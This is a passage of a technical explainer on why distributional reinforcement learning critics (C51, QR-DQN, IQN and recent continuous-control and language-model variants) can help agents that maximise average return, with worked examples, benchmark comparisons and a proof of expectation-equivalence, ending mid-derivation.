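# Why predicting the distribution of returns helps agents that only maximise the average

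## Returns, critics and why the average should be enough

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Most agents are risk-neutral, meaning they aim for the highest average reward regardless of how widely the results vary. To choose an action, such an agent needs a forecast of each action's average result, which is what the standard algorithms provide. Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, built an agent that forecasts the whole probability distribution of results instead. It still picked the action with the highest average, so the extra information did not directly affect its decisions. Yet it scored higher on a standard set of Atari video games than comparable agents that forecast only averages. This is odd under the textbook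 theory, in which a risk-neutral agent needs only the averages.

### A commute as a decision problem

*Going beyond average for reinforcement learning*, DeepMind's public account of its 2017 work, uses the example of a woman who commutes by train. Her journey has three five-minute stretches. One day in five the train breaks down, which adds 15 minutes. We will assume that it breaks down on the last stretch.

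In reinforcement learning terms, her position along the line is the state, and taking the train or walking is an action. A policy is a rule that gives an action (or a probability for each action) in every state. After each step the agent receives a reward, which here is minus the number of minutes the step took. The return is the total reward from some point on. Here it is −15 on a good day and −30 on a bad one, and it averages −18, although no single journey takes 18 minutes.

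Many tasks have no natural end, so the usual definition of the return shrinks later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

A reward ten steps away is multiplied by γ¹⁰, where γ is the discount factor. Setting γ below 1 keeps the total finite even if the task never ends. The commute does end, so γ can be 1 here.

Write Q(s,a) for the average return after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. The mathematician Richard Bellman gave the relation that makes Q computable:

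Q(s,a) = E[R + γQ(s′,a′)]

E is the average over everything random, R is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state and a′ is the next action. At the third station the commuter has 5 minutes left plus a one-in-five chance of 15 more, so Q is −8. At the second station Q is −5 plus that −8, or −13, and at the first it is −18. Each forecast depends on later steps only through the forecast one step later. Replacing Q(s′,a′) with the highest Q available in s′ gives a second equation, which finds the best policy instead of evaluating a given one. An agent that has solved it only has to take the action with the highest Q in every state to earn the highest possible average.

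Measuring a policy by an average of its possible outcomes was already a convention before algorithms used it. Bellemare (2023), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, a lecture at MIT, quotes Bellman describing the idea in 1957 as "fairly unanimously accepted".

### How a critic learns an average

The critic is the part of the agent that predicts returns. In some systems, its predictions help train a separate policy network. Q-learning methods, which most early distributional work used, have no separate policy network, and the agent chooses actions by comparing the critic's predictions.

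A critic does not know how often trains break down and has to learn from experience, one step at a time. The usual method, temporal-difference learning, nudges each prediction towards a slightly better-informed one:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γQ(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

Here r + γQ(s′,a′) is the target and α is a small step size. Suppose the critic predicts −8 at the third station and α is 0.1. After a smooth ride of 5 minutes, the prediction rises to −7.7. After a breakdown, when the ride takes 20 minutes, it falls to −9.2. With four smooth rides for every breakdown, four rises of 0.3 balance one fall of 1.2, so the updates average out to zero at −8. Minimising squared error also gives −8, because the average is the number with the smallest expected squared distance from the outcomes. This is why a scalar critic, which outputs a single number, usually trains on squared error.

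At the earlier stations, the target includes the critic's own prediction for the next station. This is called bootstrapping, which Bellemare and colleagues describe with a textbook phrase, "learn a guess from a guess". It lets the agent learn before the journey ends, but the targets change whenever the critic does.

The critic can be a table when there are only a few stations, but for video-game screens it has to be a neural network, and correcting one prediction then changes the predictions for many other states. *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2015) introduced the deep Q-network, or DQN, the baseline for much of what follows. The paper traced the instability of such networks to several causes: successive observations resemble each other, a small change in Q can change the policy and therefore the data the agent collects, and the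 predictions are correlated with their targets.

DQN has two remedies. Experience replay stores past steps in a memory and trains on random draws from it, which breaks up the correlations between neighbouring observations. A target network is a copy of the critic that computes the targets and stays frozen between periodic updates, so the function that produces the targets is fixed for a while. Neither remedy stops the targets from drifting in the long run as the policy and the critic change, and several explanations of the distributional gain rely on this non-stationarity.

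### The same equation for a whole distribution

Let Z(s,a) be the return itself, a random quantity whose average is Q(s,a). It obeys an equation of the same shape:

Z(s,a) =ᴰ R + γZ(s′,a′)

The sign =ᴰ means "has the same probability distribution as". Today's journey and tomorrow's may take different times, but each duration has the same probability on both sides of the equation. At the third station, the commuter has 5 minutes left with probability 0.8 and 20 with probability 0.2. One station earlier, the possibilities are 10 and 25 minutes, and at the start they are 15 and 30. This equation keeps the two kinds of day separate at each station, while the ordinary equation averages them to 8, 13 and 18 minutes.

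Computing the right-hand side means shrinking the next state's distribution by γ, shifting it by the reward, and mixing the results over the possible next states. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Munos, Bellemare and colleagues, 2019) includes a slide with an example of how much information an average can leave out. An agent receives 1 or 0 on a coin toss at every step, with γ = ½. The average return V satisfies V = ½ + ½V, so V = 1. The return itself is spread evenly from 0 to 2, because its binary digits are random. Halving it gives an even spread from 0 to 1, and adding the coin toss restores the original distribution, as the distributional equation requires.

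Z describes chance in the world and in the agent's own future actions, not the agent's ignorance. A critic that has learned the commute's probabilities exactly will still predict two possible durations. Bellemare and colleagues stress this distinction, which matters for any proposal to use the predicted spread as a guide to what the agent has yet to learn.

For a fixed policy, the distributional equation has the same convergence guarantee as the ordinary one. Repeatedly applying its right-hand side to any starting guess makes the guess converge to the true distribution. The proof measures the gap between two distributions by the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the amount of probability to be moved times how far it has to go. Each application multiplies the largest gap by at most γ.

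### The puzzle

The commuter could also walk, which takes exactly 18 minutes every day. Walking and taking the train have the same average return, −18, but walking has no spread, while the train returns −15 on four days and −30 on the fifth. Someone with a meeting might care a great deal about the difference. A risk-neutral agent is indifferent between the two, and if the walk took 17 minutes, the agent would walk, however the train's returns were spread around their average of −18.

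So the distribution plays no part in the choice between two actions. It could still matter indirectly, if knowing the spread at one station helped to compute the average at the one before. Taking averages on both sides of the distributional equation rules this out:

E[Z(s,a)] = E[R] + γE[Z(s′,a′)]

This is Bellman's original equation with E[Z] in place of Q. It contains no variance, percentile or worst case. The same is true when learning the best policy, because the next action a′ is the one with the highest average return. A risk-neutral agent needs only E[Z] to rank actions, and it can learn E[Z] without knowing anything else about Z, so the rest of the distribution seems unnecessary.

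*Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* (Marthe, Garivier and Vernade, 2023) shows that a Bellman-style recursion can optimise few summaries of the return Z exactly, even when it tracks the full distribution. For tasks of fixed length without discounting, the only continuous summaries it can optimise exactly are the average and the exponential utilities (1/λ) log E[exp(λZ)], which favour spread when λ is positive and penalise it when λ is negative. Classical methods can optimise all of these without learning the distribution. With discounting, only the average remains. Percentiles cannot be optimised exactly this way, and neither can conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst given fraction of outcomes. Marthe and colleagues conclude that the benefit of distributional learning "lies elsewhere", and they suggest greater stability as a possible benefit.

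A further problem is that most statistics of a distribution, unlike the average, cannot be updated from the same statistics one step later. Suppose a train is equally likely to take either of two lines, whose median delays are 0 and 10 minutes. Those two medians don't determine the overall median. If the first line has no delay with probability 0.6 and a 20-minute delay otherwise, while the second is always 10 minutes late, the overall median is 10 minutes. If the first line is always on time, while the second is 10 minutes late with probability 0.6 and on time otherwise, the two medians are the same as before but the overall median is 0.

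Rowland, Dadashi and colleagues (2019), in *Statistics and Samples in Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, named the missing property Bellman closedness. The average has this property by itself, and the average and variance have it together. The two leading distributional algorithms learn finite sets of numbers that lack it, so their predictions can settle on wrong values even when the critic is a plain table. *Bellman Unbiasedness* (2024) proves that, for percentiles, no list of additional statistics fixes this. A distributional critic therefore puts effort into learning extra quantities, gets some of them slightly wrong by construction, and ignores them when choosing actions, so if anything one would expect it to do worse than a critic that learns only the average.

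### Two ways to store a distribution

A network cannot output an arbitrary distribution, since that would take infinitely many numbers. The main designs use a finite set of return values and their probabilities, fixing either the values or the probabilities and learning the other.

The 2017 agent, C51, fixes the possible returns and learns their probabilities. It lays 51 values at equal distances between −10 and 10, and for each action the network outputs a probability pᵢ for every value zᵢ. This makes it a categorical critic, one that treats the prediction of a return as a choice among labelled bins. To build a target, C51 takes the predicted distribution at the next state, for the action with the highest average, and moves each value zⱼ to r + γzⱼ. The moved values rarely land on the grid, so a projection step splits the probability of each between its two nearest neighbours, the nearer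 one getting more. Training then minimises the cross-entropy between the projected target probabilities mᵢ and the prediction:

L = −Σᵢ mᵢ log pᵢ(s,a)

This is the standard loss for classifying images or predicting the next word.

The commuter example shows what the projection does. Suppose the grid points are −30, −20, −10 and 0. A return of −5 is midway between −10 and 0, so each gets half of its probability. The third station's distribution becomes 0.2 at −20, 0.4 at −10 and 0.4 at 0. The critic now gives a probability of 0.4 to a journey of zero minutes, but the average is still −8. *A Comparative Analysis of Expected and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Lyle, Castro and Bellemare, 2019) proves that the projection preserves the average, provided that no return falls outside the grid. *An Analysis of Categorical Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Rowland, Bellemare and colleagues,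 2018) proves that learning from samples converges when the updates include such a projection.

Dabney, Rowland and colleagues (2017), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression*, reversed the earlier design with an agent, QR-DQN, that fixes the probabilities and learns the returns. For each action, it outputs N returns, θ₁ to θ_N, each representing an equal share, 1/N, of the probability. Output i estimates the return that the outcome falls below with probability τᵢ = (2i − 1)/(2N), the midpoint of its share. With N = 5, these levels are 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent. This makes the critic a quantile critic, which needs no preset range of returns.

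A lopsided penalty steers each output to its level. Let u be the target minus the estimate. The quantile loss is

ρ(u) = τu if u ≥ 0, and (1 − τ)|u| if u < 0

For τ = 0.9, an estimate that is too low is penalised nine times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount, so the estimate rises until only a tenth of the outcomes lie above it. In the temporal-difference version, the output moves up by ατ when the target is above it and down by α(1 − τ) when the target is below it, however far away the target is. An ordinary scalar update is proportional to the error, so a single extreme outcome can move the estimate a long way.

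QR-DQN computes one target from each output at the next state, compares every output at the current state with every target, and adds up the losses. Dabney and colleagues also tried a smoothed form, the quantile Huber loss, which replaces the corner at u = 0 with a squared error for small u and keeps the lopsided weights.

At the third station, five outputs would settle at −20, −5, −5, −5 and −5, which average to the correct −8. Four outputs would settle at −20, −5, −5 and −5, which average to −8.75. Unlike C51's projection, the quantile form can therefore distort the average that the agent acts on. The error shrinks as the number of outputs grows, and QR-DQN used 200.

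| | Scalar critic (DQN) | C51 | QR-DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output per action | one average | 51 probabilities | 200 return values |
| Fixed in advance | nothing | the return values and their range | the probability levels |
| Loss | squared error, clipped for large errors | cross-entropy | quantile or quantile Huber |
| Number used to choose an action | the output itself | Σᵢ pᵢzᵢ | the mean of the outputs |

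The bottom row is the same quantity in all three columns, but the other rows differ. Moving from DQN to C51 changes what the critic predicts and the loss it trains on. Moving to QR-DQN changes both of those and, in the original experiments, also changes the optimiser from RMSProp to Adam. If the score rises after either switch, we can't tell from the score alone which change caused it.

### The explanations on offer in 2017

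Bellemare and colleagues called it surprising that learning the distribution should change how an agent behaves if it only maximises expected return. They explained this by saying that "learning distributions matters in the presence of approximation". Learning the distribution would not help an agent that uses a table and has unlimited data, but it might help one that trains a neural network on targets that keep changing. They listed five possible reasons, which they offered as conjectures.

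One proposed explanation was that C51 reduces chattering, in which an agent with an approximate critic flips back and forth between policies. An update makes one action look best, the agent's behaviour and targets change accordingly, and the next update favours the other action again. Bellemare and colleagues proposed that C51 softens these flips by blending the alternating distributions into one. Their own theory complicates this explanation, because a tiny change in the averages can cause a large change in the distribution. Take a state with two actions, one that always pays 0 and one that pays ε + 1 or ε − 1 with equal chance. When ε moves from just above zero to just below, the best action changes. The best average barely moves, but the distribution passed back to earlier states jumps from two separate spikes to a single spike at 0. They proved that when the agent always takes the action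 it currently rates best, the averages converge at the usual rate under repeated updates, but the distributions may never settle. A scalar critic taking small steps also blends its alternating targets, so the hypothesis needs some reason why blending distributions works better. *ES-C51* (2025) treats these switches between greedy actions as a source of instability in C51 and changes the update rule to remove them.

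A related idea is state aliasing, in which two situations look identical to the agent but lead to different results. In the game Pong, C51 could not predict exactly when the next point would register, and its predicted distribution had two peaks, one for a reward still to come and one for a reward already received. On this account, a critic that can represent both possibilities has a steadier target than one whose single number shifts back and forth between them.

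The conjecture about richer predictions is that they help the network form useful internal features, because predicting 51 probabilities gives it 51 related things to learn from the same experience. Earlier work had found that auxiliary predictions, which the agent never acts on, can help in this way. The extra predictions here are also closely tied to the return, whose average the agent maximises.

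Bellemare and colleagues also suggested that predicting a distribution makes it convenient to build in assumptions. For example, C51's grid stops at 10, so the algorithm treats all returns above 10 as equivalent. They found that clipping DQN's values in a similar way made DQN perform considerably worse in most games, and they could not readily explain why.

The last possible explanation was optimisation. The gain might come from using cross-entropy between categorical distributions, which is a fairly easy loss to minimise. Their experiments hinted at this. A simplified variant with only two possible returns beat DQN in three of the five games they used for development, even though it has one free number per action and so carries no more information than an average. Five games are few, but if the result held up more widely, part of the gain would have nothing to do with knowing the distribution.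 However, they had also tried a similar loss on continuous distributions, without success, so a loss of this general type was evidently not enough.

The question was still open in 2019, when Munos and colleagues wrote on a slide that "in the end we only use their mean". They listed richer representations, help with aliased states, and the replacement of squared-error regression with standard deep learning tools as possible reasons for the benefit. Lyle and colleagues narrowed the 2017 list to three candidates (less chattering, easier optimisation and auxiliary predictions) and noted that little theory supported them. They also showed that in simple enough settings the two kinds of critic produce exactly the same averages, so explaining the benefit requires identifying what changes when a deep network replaces the table.

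## How much distributional critics raise average returns

Learning the distribution has a smaller effect in later experiments that come closer to changing only the critic than the enormous one suggested by the early Atari scores. In several of these later experiments, it lowers average returns.

### The Atari record

Most of the early evidence comes from 57 Atari games. An agent trains on each game separately for 200 million frames, which is more than a month of play at normal speed. Points in one game mean something different from points in another, so researchers rescale each score:

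normalised score = (agent − random) / (human − random)

The table shows the mean and median scores over the 57 games, on a scale where random play gets 0% and a human tester gets 100%. *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2018) compiled these figures and introduced IQN, a quantile critic that takes a probability level as an input and outputs the return at that level, so it needs no fixed list of levels.

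| Agent | Critic | Mean | Median | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | scalar | 228% | 79% | 1 |
| C51 | categorical | 701% | 178% | 1 |
| QR-DQN | quantile | 864% | 193% | 3 |
| IQN | quantile | 1,019% | 218% | 5 |

C51 more than doubles DQN's median and triples its mean. Bellemare and colleagues also found that C51 overtook a fully trained DQN in 45 of the 57 games within 50 million frames. DQN was an old baseline by 2017, but C51 also beat the best comparable scalar agent of the time, which had a mean of 592% and a median of 172%. That agent had a different network layout and used prioritised replay, which replays surprising experiences more often. C51 had neither addition, though its median was only 6 points higher.

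A seed fixes the random numbers in a training run, and two runs that differ only in their seed can end with very different scores. The DQN and C51 rows come from one run per game. When Dabney and colleagues first published QR-DQN in 2017, they reported a median of 211%, against 193% in the later table. That 18-point difference is larger than QR-DQN's 15-point lead over C51, so the order of the distributional agents is much less certain than it looks in the table.

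The means are even harder to interpret, because a single game with a score of 10,000% adds 175 percentage points to an average over 57 games, which is a quarter of C51's average. The median avoids this problem, but it wouldn't change if the scores on nearly half the games fell to zero. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) recommended the interquartile mean instead, which discards the top and bottom quarters of the results and averages the rest.

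### The optimiser changed too

For C51, as for QR-DQN, the optimiser changed along with the prediction. Bellemare and colleagues replaced DQN's RMSProp with Adam. (Both are rules for turning the gradient of the loss into changes to the network's weights.) They then tuned one of Adam's constants and the range of C51's grid on five of the 57 games used in the final evaluation. The DQN scores came from the older agent with its original settings. So the best-known comparison in this field changes the optimiser and the amount of tuning as well as the prediction and the loss.

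In *Revisiting Rainbow*, Obando-Ceron and Castro (2021) retrained DQN on the Atari games with different combinations of optimiser and loss. Adam with squared error did better than the original DQN's combination of RMSProp and clipped error. An agent with a scalar critic can therefore close part of the gap to C51 without learning a distribution.

Adding C51's distributional critic to DQN gave mixed results on small tasks, where many more runs were feasible. On its own, the critic sometimes hurt performance, for example on Acrobot (swinging up a two-jointed pendulum) and on a simplified version of the Atari game Freeway. Removing it from a stronger agent sometimes improved performance.

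### Taking the distribution out of a finished agent

That stronger agent was Rainbow, and its original ablation is better evidence than the Atari table. *Rainbow* (Hessel, Modayil and colleagues, 2017) combined six extensions of DQN, including C51's critic, and reached a median of 223% on the 57 games after 200 million frames. The ablation removed each extension in turn. All the variants used Adam, so the optimiser can't explain the differences between them.

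Removing the distributional critic lowered the median score. Only removing prioritised replay or multi-step targets lowered it more. Multi-step targets add up several real rewards before relying on the critic's own prediction. The agent without distributions matched the full agent for the first 40 million frames, then fell behind. Most of the shortfall was in games where the agent already played at or above human level.

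C51 had overtaken a fully trained DQN in most games by 50 million frames, but removing the distribution from Rainbow made no visible difference for most of that time. Adam may have produced much of C51's early lead, or Rainbow's other extensions may already speed up early learning and leave less for the distribution to add. The ablation also does not fully isolate the distribution's effect. Rainbow used the distributional loss to decide which experiences to replay, so removing the distribution also changed the replay order.

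Barth-Maron, Hoffman and colleagues (2018) applied distributional critics to continuous control in *Distributed Distributional Deterministic Policy Gradients*. In these tasks an action is a set of forces on a robot's joints, and a separate policy network has to produce it. Their agent, D4PG, combined a distributional critic with multi-step targets, prioritised replay and many copies of the agent collecting data in parallel. They compared it with D3PG, the same agent with a scalar critic, on simulated control, manipulation and obstacle-course tasks. The paper reports learning curves of the return per episode, with no single overall score. Multi-step targets helped most, followed by the distributional critic, which made the biggest difference on the hardest tasks, such as making a humanoid run.

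### Swapping the critic in recent agents

Recent agents for continuous control often include a distributional critic by default, but few papers test what it adds. In *FLAG*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this on one task, Dog-run, where a simulated dog with 38 control inputs learns to run. They trained their agent with its usual distributional critic and then with a scalar one, keeping everything else fixed. After a million steps, the interquartile mean of the normalised return (1 is the maximum) was 0.680 with the distributional critic and 0.576 with the scalar critic.

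The distributional critic alone raised the return by 18%. With five seeds per version, the 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly (0.646 to 0.768 with the distributional critic, 0.440 to 0.673 without it). The difference may still be real, but its size is very uncertain. Other design choices in the same agent mattered about as much. Removing a small memory of recently improved actions lowered the return to 0.601, and different schedules for narrowing the agent's search around its current action gave returns from 0.269 to 0.732. Kim and colleagues tested the critic on only one of the twelve tasks in their main comparison, because they ran the test to check that the critic did not explain their lead over rival methods.

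It's also unclear whether this experiment tests the benefit of knowing the return distribution. FLAG's critic outputs probabilities for 101 fixed return values, as C51's does. But C51's target is a whole distribution, while FLAG averages the predicted distribution at the next state, computes a single target return from that average, and splits the probability between the two fixed values nearest to it. The individual targets contain no information about the spread of returns. The 18% is therefore evidence for training a critic by classification, not evidence that agents benefit from knowing the return distribution.

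Ding, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared more critics on more tasks in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Diffusion Bridge Critics*. They paired different critics with the policy network from soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm for continuous control that rewards the policy for keeping its actions varied. They trained each combination for a million steps on five simulated robots, with three seeds. The table gives average returns.

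| Critic | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Humanoid | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar (SAC) | 6,122 | 12,776 | 3,631 | 5,207 | 4,854 |
| IQN | 3,487 | 10,930 | 3,302 | 4,729 | 4,767 |
| DSAC | 2,013 | 12,974 | 3,523 | 3,443 | 3,297 |
| Value Diffusion | 3,850 | 4,285 | 1,053 | 4,887 | 2,534 |
| Value Flows | 2,650 | 8,200 | 3,310 | 4,950 | 2,626 |
| TQC | 6,343 | 13,996 | 3,705 | 5,269 | 5,803 |
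| DBC | 6,501 | 13,788 | 3,733 | 5,907 | 6,138 |

DSAC models returns as a bell curve, while Value Diffusion and Value Flows sample possible returns using generative models similar to those that produce images. Across these three critics and IQN, the scalar critic scored higher in 19 of 20 comparisons. IQN, which had the best median in the Atari table, scored 43% below the scalar critic on Ant.

Only TQC and DBC beat the scalar critic on every task, and both discard their highest predicted returns to guard against overestimation. Their success could therefore come from that correction. The scalar critic also corrects for overestimation, by training two networks and using the lower prediction.

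Ding and colleagues propose DBC (diffusion bridge critic), which starts from a probability level, say 0.9, and moves that number in five small steps to the return at that level. An additional "anchor" loss pulls each prediction directly towards the matching percentile of the sampled targets. In further tests on Humanoid and Walker2d, they replaced the scalar critic with DBC in three policy-learning algorithms, and returns rose by 5% to 26%.

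But DBC also adds the anchor loss, the discarded predictions and a multi-step computation, so replacing a scalar critic with DBC changes much more than whether the critic predicts a distribution. The gain also depends on the anchor loss and the number of steps. On Ant, DBC's return fell to 4,828 without the anchor loss and to 5,150 with one step instead of five, both below the scalar critic's 6,122. On Humanoid, DBC with ten steps returned 4,849, against 5,207 for the scalar critic.

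The losses are also limited evidence. Ding and colleagues ran all the rival critics in their own codebase, and a rival may do badly there because it needed different settings. They used only three seeds, and the results vary widely (DSAC's Walker2d result is 3,297 ± 1,248). They also report the average of each seed's best result, which favours methods whose performance fluctuates. For HalfCheetah, they report a version of DBC built on another algorithm, TD3, so that result can't be compared directly with SAC's. Still, nineteen losses out of twenty would be very hard to explain if predicting a distribution were enough to raise the average return.

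### Does the gain need a noisy task?

Predicting a distribution would seem to help most where outcomes are random, and *Distributional Value Gradients for Stochastic Environments* (Debes and Tuytelaars, 2026) gives some support for this. Its critic predicts a joint distribution over the return and its slope, which is how the return would change if the action changed slightly. The policy network learns from that slope, so errors in it lead directly to bad updates.

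The experiments covered six simulated-robot tasks with ten seeds. In the ordinary versions of the tasks, the method only matched the baselines, which included a scalar TD3 agent. The experiments also included two noisy versions. One multiplied all of the robot's observations by a random factor between 0.8 and 1.2, chosen afresh for each episode, and the other added random disturbances to positions and velocities. In each noisy version, the method beat every competitor on three of the six tasks.

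The competitors included IQN and another distributional critic, so the method's advantage under noise can't come only from predicting a distribution of returns. The method also learns a model of the environment, uses a different loss and discards high predictions as TQC does. Debes and Tuytelaars removed the agents' corrections for overestimation and found that these corrections were crucial for stable learning. The study also gives fairly good evidence that none of these techniques raised the final return above that of a scalar critic on the ordinary tasks, where it used more seeds than most papers do.

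The largest reported gains were on Atari, even though the games are deterministic and the early experiments added little randomness beyond the start of each episode. Some of the spread in an Atari agent's returns comes from its own occasional random actions and from what the screen doesn't show. Even so, if the benefit grew with the randomness of the task, we would not expect the largest gains on Atari.

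### Critics for language models

Reinforcement learning is now a large part of training language models to reason. The state is the text so far, and each action adds a token (a word or part of a word). The reward often comes only at the end, for example 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard method with a critic, makes tokens more likely if the result was better than the critic predicted. GRPO, a popular alternative, has no critic and instead compares several answers to the same question.

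*DVPO* (Zhu, Xi and colleagues, 2025) gave PPO a critic that predicts 200 quantiles of the return, and trained Qwen3-8B, an open language model with 8 billion parameters. *DFPO* (Zhu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) replaced the quantiles with a flow model, which learns to turn random noise into samples of the return. Both papers deliberately used unreliable rewards, treating the majority answer among the model's own attempts as correct. The table shows average accuracy over seven science and maths benchmarks after training on either science or maths questions.

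| Method | Trained on science | Trained on maths |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before this training | 34.6% | 34.6% |
| GRPO | 35.8% | 35.3% |
| PPO | 37.3% | 34.7% |
| DVPO | 39.6% | 39.7% |
| DFPO | 40.3% | 39.3% |

(The later paper gives slightly different maths figures for the baselines, 35.4% for GRPO and 34.8% for PPO.)

The gains over PPO range from 2 to 5 points. These are large compared with what PPO itself added to the original model, but they were measured on small tests. With maths training, for example, DVPO leads PPO by 5 points, and more than half of that lead comes from AIME 2024, a competition with only 30 problems. The tables have no error bars.

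Both methods also change much besides the critic's output. DVPO's critic minimises a sum of eight losses. Some of them push the predicted worst returns closer together and let the best ones spread out, which builds in a preference about the tails. The papers' ablations help separate the effect of this preference from that of plain distributional learning, and the results are not encouraging for plain distributional learning. With this risk control switched off, DVPO averaged 36.4% after science training, below PPO's 37.3%. Halving the chosen weight on risk control gave 37.0% and doubling it gave 37.4%, so only the chosen weight clearly beat PPO. Using 50 probability levels instead of 200 also lowered the score to 37.0%.

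DFPO's ablation adds the method's parts one at a time. Distributional learning alone scored 36.6%, again below PPO. Adding the flow model raised this to 38.3%, and further constraints on the tails and the flow raised it to 40.3%. These differences are too imprecise to show that a plain distributional critic is worse than a scalar one, but neither paper has evidence that predicting the distribution improves on PPO without the additional losses.

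The dialogue results are even harder to interpret because they depend on when training stops. In the DVPO experiments, which used models trained for a limited number of steps, PPO scored 85.2% and DVPO 86.8%. In the DFPO experiments, PPO had collapsed to 61.6% after 1,000 steps, while DFPO scored 87.3%. The distributional method's lead over PPO was therefore under 2 points in the first case and almost 26 in the second. DFPO usefully avoided the collapse, but it scored only one point higher than the original model's 86.3%.

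A collapse like this can have causes other than predicting a single number. *EasyPPO* (2026) traces instability in PPO's critic to the handling of overlong answers and to uneven noise in the returns. It reports that fixing these problems improves stability and performance, with a critic that still learns by regression. If the PPO baselines in other papers lack such fixes, part of the advantage of distributional critics may come from comparing them with badly trained scalar critics.

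Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DisPPO*, also use quantiles to predict a range of future results, and tested the method on tasks including maths, database queries and multi-step tool use. They argue that the same partial answer can lead to very different outcomes, which a single score hides. *Beyond Scalar Critics* makes a similar case for a critic that learns both a categorical and a quantile distribution. It describes returns for a given prompt as often long-tailed and argues that a scalar critic loses the information in those tails.

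This argument runs into difficulty when the reward is strictly 0 or 1, because the average then fixes the whole distribution, as it does in the two-outcome variant of C51. Without discounting, an average return of 0.3 can only mean a 30% chance of 1 and a 70% chance of 0. *Start Classifying* (2026) accepts this, and reports a gain from 15.88% to 18.74% on maths benchmarks after changing only the critic's output layer and loss, with a blurred single number as the target. A distributional critic could have more than the average to predict if answers earned partial credit or lost points for length or for each use of a tool. The best test would be to give both kinds of critic the same rewards, first strictly right or wrong and then graded, and see whether the distributional critic's advantage grows.

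## Where predicting the distribution makes no difference

Two agents with different critics soon choose different actions and collect different data, so a gap between their scores doesn't show what the critic itself contributed. Lyle and colleagues got round this by giving two learners the same stream of experience. One learner stores the average return for each state and action, and the other stores a distribution over returns. They start with matching averages. After every step, each applies its own update rule to the same state, action, reward, next state and next action. (Probability theorists call this kind of comparison a coupling.)

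Two update rules are expectation-equivalent if their averages, once equal, stay equal whatever the data. Lyle and colleagues proved that categorical learning in a table is expectation-equivalent to learning only the average. Under tighter conditions, this also holds when the predictions are linear functions of fixed features. In those settings, an agent that acts on averages gets the same return whether its critic predicts the distribution or only the average.

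### Why the averages stay equal

The result depends on the projection that moves C51's target back onto its grid of return values. Suppose a return y lies between two neighbouring grid values, l below it and u above it. The projection gives l a share (u − y)/(u − l) of the probability and gives u the remaining (y − l)/(u − l). The average of the two is

[l(u − y) + u(y − l)] / (u − l) = y(u − l) / (u − l) = y

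A distribution is a weighted mix of single returns, so the projection preserves its average too. Rounding each return to the nearest grid value would not preserve the average. Rowland and colleagues note that with such rounding they could not guarantee that the agent learns the best policy.

The proof also needs a grid that covers every possible return, because cutting off returns at the ends would change the average. If every reward is between −R and R, a grid from −R/(1 − γ) to R/(1 − γ) is wide enough. With the usual Atari settings (rewards between −1 and 1, and γ = 0.99), that grid runs from −100 to 100, so C51's grid of −10 to 10 doesn't strictly meet the requirement.

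The rest of the proof is an induction. Suppose the two learners' averages match for every state and action after t steps. The next piece of experience starts with action a in state s, and leads to reward r, next state s′ and next action a′. The scalar learner mixes its old prediction with the target:

Qₜ₊₁(s,a) = (1 − α)Qₜ(s,a) + α[r + γQₜ(s′,a′)]

The distributional learner mixes its old distribution Pₜ with the projected target distribution M in the same proportions:

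Pₜ₊₁(s,a) = (1 − α)Pₜ(s,a) + αM

The average of a mixture is the weighted sum of its components' averages, using the mixture's weights. By assumption, Pₜ(s,a) has average Qₜ(s,a). M has average r + γQₜ(s′,a′), because multiplying every return by γ and adding r does the same to the average, and the projection doesn't change the average. So Pₜ₊₁(s,a) has average Qₜ₊₁(s,a). No other entry in either table changes, so the averages still match after t + 1 steps. Since they matched at the start, by induction they match after every step.

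The proof works for any next action a′, provided both learners use the same one. If each learner chooses actions by comparing its own averages, they also make the same choices, given the same random numbers and tie-breaking rule. They would then follow the same path even without a shared stream of data.

### One update in numbers

Suppose a distributional learner uses a grid of return values 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and currently gives 0 and 4 a probability of one half each. Its average is 2, which is also the scalar learner's prediction. The agent receives a reward of 1 and moves to a state whose predicted return is 1 or 4 with equal probability. The discount factor γ is 0.5 and the step size is 0.2.

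The scalar learner needs only the next state's average, 2.5. Its target is 1 + 0.5 × 2.5 = 2.25, and it moves its estimate a fifth of the way there, from 2 to 2.05.

The distributional learner turns the next state's two returns into 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 and 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3. The value 3 is on the grid. The value 1.5 is midway between 1 and 2, so each of them gets half of its probability. The learner then takes 80% of its old distribution and 20% of the target:

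| Return value | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current prediction | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Projected target | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.25 |
| New prediction | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.05 |

### From tables to linear features

The simplest alternative to a table is to describe each state and action by a vector of features φ and make each prediction a weighted sum of those features, θ·φ. The features are fixed, and the agent learns only the weights θ. As in a neural network, an update for one state also changes the predictions for other states.

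The distributional version needs a loss to minimise. Lyle and colleagues used the Cramér distance, which compares cumulative probabilities. Write F(x) for the predicted probability that the return is at most x, and F′(x) for the same probability under the target. The squared Cramér distance is

∫ (F(x) − F′(x))² dx

Rowland and colleagues had shown that the C51 projection, which began as a heuristic, gives the distribution on the grid that is closest to the target by this measure. On an evenly spaced grid, the squared distance is the gap between neighbouring grid values times the sum of squared errors in the cumulative probabilities F. The distributional learner can therefore fit these probabilities by ordinary least squares, with a separate set of weights for each grid value.

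This preserves the equivalence because the average is itself a simple sum of cumulative probabilities. On a grid with spacing c and highest value z_K,

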